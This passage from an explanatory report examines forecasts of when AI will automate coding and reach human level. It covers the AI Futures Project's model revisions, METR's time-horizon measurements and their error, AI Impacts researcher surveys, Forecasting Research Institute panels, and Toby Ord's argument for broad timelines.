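The time-horizon model's median forecast became two years later, and its range grew from 14 years to 26. Little about AI could have changed in a month, so most of the extra width must have come from uncertainty that the first version left out. titotal notes that the new version no longer treats the 10% rate at which doubling times shorten as exact. The curve would reach infinity after 45 months at a rate of 10%, but after 90 months at 5% and 22.5 months at 20%.

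Lifland had already expected the model to be wrong in ways he couldn't identify. His overall forecast in April allowed for such errors and for factors outside the models. It had a median of 2030 and a range of 2026 to after 2050, which was much wider than the range from his time-horizon model, and it needed less correction afterwards.

### The December 2025 model

In December 2025, the AI Futures Project replaced both models with a more detailed one, the AI Futures Model. It ties the time horizon to effective compute rather than to calendar time, so if growth in computing power or staff slows, growth in the horizon slows too. The model's main milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human programmers. This milestone is somewhat less demanding than a superhuman coder.

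*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) explains why the new model predicts later dates than the old time-horizon model. With Lifland's median inputs and accelerating doublings, the old model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new one predicted December 2031.

| Change | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| Revised inputs, mostly about how the time horizon grows | 1 year |
| Smaller speed-up from AI helping with AI research | 2 years |
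| Slower expected growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Treating computing power for experiments as a limit on research | 1 year |

Only about 0.6 years of the delay came from the 80% horizon growing more slowly than Lifland had predicted. Most of the rest came from changes to the model rather than new evidence. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the rate of research, algorithms would improve twice as fast indefinitely, and it didn't account for good ideas becoming harder to find. It also contained a programming error. In one example, a research speed-up that was supposed to grow from 1.1 to 8.5 times should have been 1.87 at the halfway point, but the code put it at 3.06. Lifland and Jurkovic estimate that this error alone made their median about nine months too early.

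In December 2025, Lifland's overall forecast for the automated coder had a 10th percentile of mid-2027, a median of mid-2032 and a 90th percentile of 2085. The model alone gave him a median of late 2030 and a 90th percentile of 2062, but he moved both later to allow for unknown mistakes and shortages of training data. After eight months of new data and a rebuilt model, his range from the 10th to the 90th percentile was almost 58 years wide.

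Kokotajlo was similarly unsure whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough for an automated coder or whether 100 years would be necessary. When he assumed constant growth in the model and kept his other inputs unchanged, the forecast date for the automated coder was five years later, in 2034. When he also used the faster recent doubling time of about four months, the date was 2030.

A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should reduce its uncertainty. The group replied that it should on average, but that uncertainty "could easily go up". If progress seemed slower than expected, more probability would move to later years, when the group expects computing power and staff to grow more slowly. Each further step in capability would then take longer, which would spread the forecast over more years.

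Many newspapers reported the December revision as a large retreat from 2027. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (AI Futures Project, 2026) explains that some reports compared the old model's most likely year with the new model's median. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for human-level AI was already 2028, and Lifland's was 2031. The most likely year comes before the median in a distribution with a long late tail, so this comparison exaggerated the change.

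### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, published by METR in February 2026, uses eight parameters where the AI Futures Model uses 33. Kwa objects that the larger model is far too sensitive to the parameter that sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon is than the one before. Changing that parameter could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa suspects that the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the parameter well.

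Kwa therefore leaves the horizon out and models the share of AI research tasks that AI can do. As effective compute grows, this share rises along an S-shaped curve that approaches 100% but never reaches it. If AI does its tasks almost instantly, automating a share f of the tasks speeds up the work by a factor of 1/(1 − f). Automating 50% doubles the pace, and automating 99% multiplies it by 100. Kwa's median date for 99% automation is in 2032, although he assumes capabilities never accelerate in the way the AI Futures Project expects.

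Kwa argues that direct estimates of uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up people's work, can give much narrower ranges than the time horizon. One of the AI Futures Model's authors doubted this because so little is known about present uplift or how it grows, and thought Kwa's model gave an implausibly high probability of 99% automation before 2040. Kwa replied that even rough figures are evidence against the latest dates. If AI could do at most 20% of the work at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later, its share is rising too fast to fit a date as late as 2049. But he agreed that he was less certain overall than his model implied. After discussing it, both thought uplift could plausibly be the better measure by the end of 2026.

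Kwa's own inputs support some of this doubt. His range for one of them implies that AI needs between about 1,000 and 240 million times as much effective compute to go from doing 50% of the work to doing 99%. If effective compute kept growing 13-fold a year, roughly his rate for early 2026, that increase would take between 2.7 and 7.5 years. The forecast still depends on a number that nobody has measured well, even though it no longer depends on a required horizon.

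### Measurement error in the time horizon

In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted its curves, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. METR's confidence intervals often extend a factor of two in each direction, mainly because the results depend on which tasks are in the test. When METR later left out the tasks whose descriptions are public, the 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from about 12 hours to 7.

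A model's 50% horizon can fall even when its record improves. METR changed the data for Opus 4.6 to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes, and its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve slope gently, which kept the predicted success rate on long tasks high. Removing those failures made the curve steeper. The 80% horizon, however, nearly doubled, to more than two hours.

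The task lengths are also uncertain. METR found that about 80% of individual human times were within a factor of three of a task's true length, and about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four. The longest recorded lengths are more likely to be overestimates, which exaggerates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower their 50% horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out any reduction from zero to 60%.

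These errors have a modest effect on the forecast date if the doubling time is known. If the true horizon is half the reported one, reaching the requirement takes one more doubling, which is four months at the recent pace. A twofold error in either direction therefore adds about eight months to the width of the forecast, while not knowing whether the requirement is one month or ten years adds 27 months. The 20% correction would change the date by little more than a month.

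Measurement error matters more when forecasters try to tell whether doublings are getting faster. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose 15-minute horizon was the starting point of the April 2025 model, came out about a year before Opus 4.6. Over 12 months, constant doublings every 4.5 months would have raised the 80% horizon to 95 minutes. If each doubling had taken 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would have reached 115 minutes. METR's figure of 70 minutes was below both but within a factor of two of either, so a year of progress gave almost no evidence about which curve was right. METR had also revised its set of tasks in the meantime, which makes the comparison even rougher.

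Better measurements may be hard to get. METR's task set has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so it provides little evidence about horizons of months or years. Kokotajlo expects longer tasks to be much more expensive to build and time. He worries that METR may give up measuring horizons by 2027, when the horizons might start to grow much faster.

### The April 2026 update

By April 2026, new models had continued the fast growth seen since 2024. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Because Opus 4.6 had impressed him, Kokotajlo also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one. His median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from 2032 to mid-2030.

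In a rough calculation with constant doublings, the shorter doubling time brings the forecast forward more than the lower horizon requirement does. Going from a 70-minute horizon to three working years requires 12.3 doublings, which would take 68 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 49 months at 4. Lowering the requirement to one year removes another 6 months. The measured trend moved the forecast but did not settle what horizon is enough. In the December model, Lifland's median requirement had been about 125 years, compared with Kokotajlo's three.

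Both forecasters saw the same data and moved their medians in the same direction by similar amounts, so the medians stayed about two years apart. Lifland's overall median had moved from 2030 in April 2025 to 2032 and then back to 2030, although the earlier forecast was for the more demanding superhuman coder. These changes are small compared with a range almost 58 years wide, so they don't suggest he was overreacting.

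### Coding uplift and revenue as new anchors

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added two other ways to estimate how much effective compute an automated coder will need. It said it was relying less on the time horizon because nobody knows what horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon does, and because forecasters disagree strongly about how much the horizon's growth will accelerate.

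The preferred new anchor is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the work of software engineers at leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so the extrapolation uses the excess over 1. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for the excess, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19. This takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which would put the automated coder in the spring of 2028.

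The final uplift matters much less here than the required horizon did in the earlier model. The full AI Futures Model gives a median of 32 instead of 20, which would add less than four months to Kokotajlo's calculation. But the present uplift is very uncertain. Kokotajlo thought 1.04 was roughly the lowest plausible value, based on a METR study that probably underestimated uplift because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 gave an average of 4. The wait would be 13 months starting from 4 and 44 months starting from 1.04. These are extremes, not an 80% range, but they are about as far apart as the 14 and 41 months in the illustration with the unknown requirement. Using uplift moves much of the uncertainty from the end of the trend to its beginning, where better studies could reduce it.

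The growth rate of uplift also rests on thin evidence. Two Anthropic surveys about seven months apart gave uplifts of 1.25 and then 4, which implies that the excess over 1 doubled every two months. The paper lengthens this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned an unusually capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. It argues that employees may exaggerate, but that this would distort the trend only if the exaggeration had grown. However, the surveys weren't directly comparable, because the first figure was a median among especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second was a geometric mean. Kokotajlo used a longer doubling time of five months, partly because he deferred to other researchers' impressions.

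The other new anchor is the revenue of the leading AI company. Revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined score from many AI tests. The authors extend this relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first builds an automated coder. Revenue is easy to measure, but it also depends on prices and on how much computing power a company devotes to customers.

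### Whether agreement between the methods counts as evidence

All three methods gave similar dates for the automated coder. This made Kokotajlo slightly more confident, because he had guessed the inputs for each method before calculating the dates. If the methods had serious and unrelated faults, they probably wouldn't agree so closely. He also compared real progress with the AI 2027 scenario. At 75% of the scenario's pace, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60%, it would arrive in early 2028. He considered these dates further agreement.

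Agreement is weaker evidence when the methods share assumptions. All three methods rely on the same model of how computing power will grow and how AI will speed up research, and the same few people chose the inputs. The authors say they may have been unconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. Lifland saw the results of the simple uplift calculation before he set his uplift inputs. Birge had taken agreement between measurements of the speed of light as a sign of accuracy, but the measurements turned out to share an error.

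If the three methods share an error, combining them as if they were independent would narrow the range too much, as with the estimates of climate sensitivity. The AI Futures Project mostly avoids this problem by mixing the three distributions, as Cotra did with her anchors. A mixture of three similar distributions is about as wide as each of them, so their agreement doesn't automatically narrow the forecast. Kokotajlo used his own judgment to raise his confidence slightly.

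Brendan Halstead, another author, moved in the opposite direction. With his inputs, the model gave a 70% chance of an automated coder by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and reduced the figures to 60% and 80%. Some of the factors he considered favoured earlier dates, such as faster investment in computing power than the model assumes. But he also thought that poor judgment or unreliable behaviour might limit AI systems' usefulness even as their technical skill improved, and he wanted to allow for unforeseen problems. His adjustment raised the chance of arrival after January 2035 from just over 10% to 20%. Even this wider range leaves out delays from regulation or deliberate pauses, because the forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible.

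## Surveys and expert panels on when AI will reach human level

The AI Futures Project's forecasts come from a few people with detailed models, while surveys ask thousands of researchers for their dates without requiring a model. AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the largest series of these surveys, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. Its questions have stayed nearly the same, so the answers show what happened to the field's range of forecasts during eight years of rapid progress.

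### Four surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals to take its survey. The main question is about high-level machine intelligence, which AI Impacts defines as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It tells respondents to consider only whether this is feasible, not whether anyone would use the machines.

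The table shows when the combined forecast reached a 10% or 50% chance. The last column is for a similar question about all human occupations. The figures for the first three surveys come from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Those for the fourth come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Researchers answered the fourth survey in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish it until September 2026.

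| Survey | All tasks, 10% chance by | All tasks, 50% chance by | All occupations, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | – | 2061 | – |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | – | 2042 | 2098 |

AI Impacts first reported 2059 for the 2022 survey and changed it to 2060 after cleaning the data.

Between 2016 and 2022 the 50% year hardly moved, so the wait became shorter only because six years had passed. Six years without human-level AI should by themselves have pushed the date later, as in the earlier illustration with computing power, so the stable date probably means that researchers also took some encouraging news into account.

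The largest change came between 2022 and 2023, when the 50% year moved 13 years earlier. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the two surveys. AI Impacts also expanded the survey from two publication venues to six, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. Forecasts for 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average over the same period, and 11 of them moved later.

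The 10% year moved only two years earlier, much less than the 50% year, so the gap between them fell from 31 years to 20. On a logarithmic scale, however, there was little or no narrowing. The wait for a 50% chance was about five times as long as the wait for a 10% chance in 2022, and about six times as long in 2023.

The 2024 figures need some caution. About 10% of those invited replied, and AI Impacts analysed 1,580 answers. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts thinks the sample probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues the survey draws on. The answers were also more than 18 months old when they were published.

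### Uncertainty within and between respondents

Half of the respondents give the chance that high-level machine intelligence will be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. The other half say in how many years that chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each person's three answers. It then averages the probabilities from all the curves for each future year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

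Averaging the years directly wouldn't work, because some people entered enormous numbers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers and found that the mean answer to the 90% question was about 457,000 years, while the median was 50 years. He also found that the gamma curve often can't pass through all three of a person's points, though using a more flexible curve barely changed the combined result.

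The combined forecast can be wide because individual respondents are unsure or because they disagree with one another. By the law of total variance, the combined variance is the average of the respondents' own variances plus the variance of their central estimates.

Suppose half of the respondents expect 2045 and half expect 2075, each with a standard deviation of 10 years. The combined standard deviation is √(100 + 225), or about 18 years. If everyone learned enough to halve their own uncertainty but kept their central dates, the combined figure would fall only to √(25 + 225), or about 16 years. If they all agreed on 2060 but stayed just as unsure, it would fall to 10 years.

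Adamczewski's figures allow a rough split of the real survey's spread into each respondent's own uncertainty and the disagreement between respondents. Among people who gave years for fixed probabilities, the median answers were 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for 50% and 50 years for 90%, so a typical respondent's 80% range was about 5 to 50 years. Answers to the 50% question ran from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th. If both spreads are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale, disagreement accounts for slightly more than half of the total variance. Even if every respondent had been certain of their own date, the combined range would have been only about a quarter narrower on that scale.

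Many respondents may not realize how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked people how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive, 44% answered "not much" and only 10% answered "a lot". Some of the disagreement follows people's backgrounds. Respondents who had been undergraduates in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest.

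Surveying more people doesn't reduce either source of width, though it can make a chart look as if the range has narrowed. Grace and colleagues plotted a band around the combined forecast that was narrower in 2023 than in 2022. They warn that the band shows how precisely the survey measured the average view, and that it shrank because about four times as many people took part, so the change isn't evidence that respondents' predictions had converged.

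The width of the range also depends on how the analyst combines the answers. Adamczewski prefers the median probability for each year to the mean, although he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. Suppose three people give probabilities of 0%, 5% and 55% for an early year, and 45%, 95% and 100% for a late one. The mean rises from 20% to 80% between the two years, while the median rises from 5% to 95%. The median makes the same answers look more certain because it ignores how far the dissenters are from the middle answer.

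The published method gives a 20% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2031 and an 80% chance by 2110. Adamczewski used the median and included the answers about occupations, which moved the dates for the same probabilities to 2048 and 2103. His range is 24 years narrower, though no respondent had changed their answers. He recommends showing disagreement among respondents separately. For automation by 2048, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60%.

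### All tasks or all occupations

If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, they could presumably do every job too, so the dates in the table's two 50% columns should be close. They were 104 years apart in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024. Since AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, the gap is unlikely to come from differences between the people who answered each one.

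Grace and colleagues don't know why answers to the questions about tasks and occupations differ, but they suggest several possibilities. Only respondents to the tasks question are told to assume that science continues without major disruption. Some people may also read the occupations question as asking when employers will actually adopt the machines, despite the instructions. Before answering the occupations question, respondents also consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then name a job they expect to be among the last that machines can do. Thinking about hard cases may make full automation seem further away.

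The answer format also affects forecasts. In 2023, people asked to give years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence within 17 years, while those asked to give probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance on it within 34. AI Impacts doesn't know which format is more accurate, so it weights them equally.

The difference between the two formats is larger than the 13-year revision between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the difference between tasks and occupations is several times larger. Part of the published range therefore comes from the questionnaire, and news about AI can't remove that part. The trend is more reliable than any single date because the questions hardly changed between surveys. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* reported a wait of 37 years for both formats combined, and in 2023 even the format that produced later dates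 gave a shorter wait than that.

### The Forecasting Research Institute's panels

Survey respondents mostly answer alone, so they have little chance to learn why others disagree. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for experts and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). The institute encouraged participants to write explanations that would improve one another's forecasts.

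In a forecasting tournament that ended in October 2022, superforecasters and experts estimated when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that artificial general intelligence (AGI) existed. The median superforecaster ended with a 1% chance by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and 75% by 2100. The experts' medians were 3%, 45.5% and 85%. Even after discussion, the experts' median for 2050 was more than twice the superforecasters'. Both groups were small, with about 30 superforecasters and at most 15 experts answering.

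The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent Longitudinal Expert AI Panel questions the same people over time. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers a round from April and May 2026. It defines AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The panelists estimated when more than half of them would agree that such a system existed.

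The median expert saw an 80% chance that the panel would agree before 2100, and the superforecasters also gave 80%. If the panel does agree by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and the superforecasters' median year was 2047. Including the 20% chance that it doesn't would move the experts' median to the later 2050s.

The two groups are now much closer. Multiplying the figures gives the experts roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, close to what the tournament's experts said in 2022. It gives the superforecasters slightly above 40%, twice their tournament figure. This comparison is rough, because medians don't strictly multiply and both the question and the participants have changed. But it suggests that the gap closed mainly because superforecasters came to expect AGI sooner. The experts' range is still wide, with 26 years between their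 25% and 75% dates.

The institute surveys the same panel repeatedly, so it can also see how much individuals revise their answers. In mid-2025 and again nine months later, it asked them to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a scale from the statistician Nate Silver. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. About three-quarters of the participants stayed within one level of their earlier answer.

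These are small changes for nine months of fast progress. They could reflect underreaction, but most people already expected AI to be very important, and news that matches expectations shouldn't move a forecast much. Checking for underreaction would require the movement test from the section on economic forecasters, with many more rounds.

### Forecasts that come due within a year

Some of the panel's other questions can be answered soon. In the same round, the institute asked for forecasts of the longest 80% time horizon that METR would measure on any AI system by the end of 2026. The longest when the survey opened on 20 April was 1.5 hours. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public.

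On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The result was already above the public's forecast and close to the other two, with more than seven months of the year left.

Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours takes about 1.2 doublings, or one every seven months over the rest of 2026, which matches METR's long-run average. If the panelists had used the recent doubling time of about four months, they would have forecast more than 6 hours. Their forecast makes sense if they doubted that the recent pace would last. One early result can't show whether it will, especially since METR's measurements are often uncertain by a factor of two.

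The panel's forecasts for the next threshold seem harder to reconcile with the trend. The median expert gave a 50% chance that an AI system would reach an 80% horizon of 8 hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster gave the same chance by 2028. If the horizon doubled every seven months from the Mythos result, it would reach 8 hours in early 2027, so the experts apparently expected a sharp slowdown.

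The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* cites an earlier finding that both groups had underestimated progress on three standard AI tests. It also reports substantial disagreement about near-term results. The median forecasts for a set of hard programming problems were low, but a quarter of the superforecasters expected AI to solve at least 60% of them by 2030.

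The Mythos result gives a panelist a clear reason to raise the year-end forecast, but its effect on the AGI forecast is less clear. Panelists who think AGI needs an 80% horizon of a few weeks should move it earlier by many months, while those who think the horizon is weak evidence of whether AI can replace professionals in every office job should hardly change it. Both reactions may be reasonable, so a near-term forecast can be clearly wrong while the distant one stays almost the same.

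### Later dates during rapid progress

Forecasters sometimes move their dates later even though AI is improving quickly. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, noted that Kokotajlo and Lifland did this during 2025. Much of that change came from corrections to their model.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, responded more clearly to new evidence. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he estimates when AI will be able to automate all AI research and development. At the start of 2025, he put the chance of this at 25% by the start of 2029 and 50% by the start of 2033. After OpenAI released GPT-5 that summer, he lowered these estimates to about 15% and 45%.

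He estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling about every 135 days that year, faster than the 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically. But he had thought a much larger jump was plausible, because companies were greatly expanding their use of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the results of its own attempts. Such a jump might have produced 50% horizons of 8 hours by the time he wrote. Companies did expand this training, but the jump did not happen.

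A forecast can fall even when AI is progressing quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that a forecaster gives a 25% chance to a sudden jump in progress. The forecaster puts the chance of full automation by 2029 at 60% if the jump happens and 12% if progress stays steady. The overall chance is then 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 12%, or 24%. If a year passes without the jump and the forecaster lowers its probability to 5%, the overall chance falls to 14%. Steady progress may still be fast by historical standards, but the original forecast already accounted for it.

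Greenblatt also worked through the steps that automation by 2029 would require. He gave a 25% chance that AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by the start of 2028, which would require the length of tasks it can complete to double every 96 days. He expected AI to take around two more years after that to automate all research engineering, and longer still to automate the rest of AI research. Later evidence could contradict each of these specific claims.

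Greenblatt's revision moved the range later without narrowing it. He took ten percentage points from the years before 2029 and gave half to 2029 through 2033 and half to later years. The reasons for a revision can also reverse. He expected doublings to take about 170 days over the following two years, but by April 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland were estimating four to four and a half months. A reader had asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into GPT-5, which OpenAI might have designed to be cheap to run instead of as capable as possible. That seems a fair worry about one model, though his argument also relied on the rest of the year's results.

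Public forecasts have moved much further over a longer period. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the average predicted wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. A table in *situational awareness a two year scorecard* puts the community's February 2026 forecast at a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. The table is secondhand and doesn't identify the question. It also gives 2040 for the AI Impacts survey that reported 2047, so its figures may be unreliable. If they are roughly right and the waiting time is normal on a logarithmic scale, the 80% range would still cover decades, from about 2027 to about 2060, despite the much earlier median.

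### Toby Ord's case for broad timelines

In 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argued that the right response to lasting disagreement among informed people is to spread one's expectations over a wide range of dates rather than ask whether AI will arrive soon or late. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI resembling a "country of geniuses" would almost certainly exist by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, had a median forecast of 2045 for the automation of all remote work.

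Both camps have shortened their forecasts in response to evidence, but they still disagree. Ord notes that people who expected AI late used to mean more than 30 years away and now often mean 10 to 20, while people who expected it early used to mean 10 to 20 years and now mean about five or fewer. He argues that a forecaster who holds a narrow range must assume that equally capable people on the other side are very unlikely to be right, although in such disputes they turn out to be right about half the time.

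Ord also points out that even people known for predicting early dates have broad ranges. For AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, Kokotajlo's most likely year is 2028 and his median is 2030. But he gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by 2028, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to after 2050. Describing this forecast as "four years away" would leave out most of his uncertainty. Ord's own forecast is for AI that is doubling the pace of scientific and technological progress and could take over the world if it had the wrong goals. His median is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years from now.

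Ord suggests that averaging the distributions that Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra gave in 2023 is a reasonable option. As with Cotra's anchors, averaging keeps the range wide for as long as the forecasters disagree, however much each of them learns. The disagreement may last. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The researchers agreed that AI agents would improve at coding and mathematics and eventually at AI development, but disagreed about when. University researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at leading AI companies.

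One reader accepted Ord's main point but said that deferring to other experts would make their own forecast only a bit wider and its median somewhat later. They gave AI a 25% chance of automating all AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five. They also preferred to publish something closer to their own view, to avoid a chain of people deferring to one another.

Experts have good reason to keep their independent forecasts visible. Suppose one forecaster expects 2030 and another 2050, each with a standard deviation of 5 years. If each averages the two distributions, both will report 2040 with a standard deviation of about 11 years. A newcomer would see two people agreeing and might take this as confirmation, although neither originally expected 2040. Ord's advice therefore works better for people who use forecasts than for people who produce them.

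The same reader thought most people working on AI risk should still plan for early arrival, because their work would make more difference in that case. Ord agrees that governments and academics should prepare more for early arrival, but he thinks specialists may be neglecting projects that take five years or more to produce results. He also warns against using a wide range to justify assuming the most convenient date, since every plausible date deserves some weight.

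Greenblatt's method is compatible with a wide range. He put more than half of his probability on dates after the start of 2033, and he still changed his forecast when a specific expectation failed. Disagreement among experts can justify a wide range, but to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, a forecaster also needs a view about which results would make early or late dates more likely.

### The vagueness of the threshold

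Forecast ranges would keep some of their width even if everyone knew exactly how AI would develop, because the point at which it becomes AGI is unclear. Ord compares the arrival of AGI to hikers climbing into a cloud. From the valley the cloud has a clear edge, but once the hikers reach it, the mist thickens so gradually that they can't say when they entered. A 2026 article in Nature argued that existing systems counted as AGI. Ord sets the bar higher but accepts that the matter is debatable.

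His threshold is civilization-scale change, such as AI that could take over from humanity if it had the wrong goals, AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, or AI that doubles the global rate of technological progress. Another reader objected that these could happen at quite different times and that each is vague. People might argue for years about whether AI could take over, or whether someone out of work was permanently unemployable.

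Ord replied that he knew of no precise definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know how much time people have to prepare, and a measurable milestone may not answer that. For example, a forecast of when AI could do 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on the last few jobs. People might reserve some of those for humans for legal or personal reasons that have little to do with how powerful AI has become. The AI Impacts question about all occupations may have the same weakness, since its answer depends on the last job.

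Another solution is to let somebody judge. The Forecasting Research Institute used Bostrom's opinion in 2022 and a majority vote of its panel in 2026. This gives the question a definite answer, but forecasters then have to predict the judges' decisions as well as the technology. The median expert's 20% chance that the panel wouldn't agree by 2100 covered both the possibility that no such system would exist and the possibility that one would exist but the panelists would still disagree about it.
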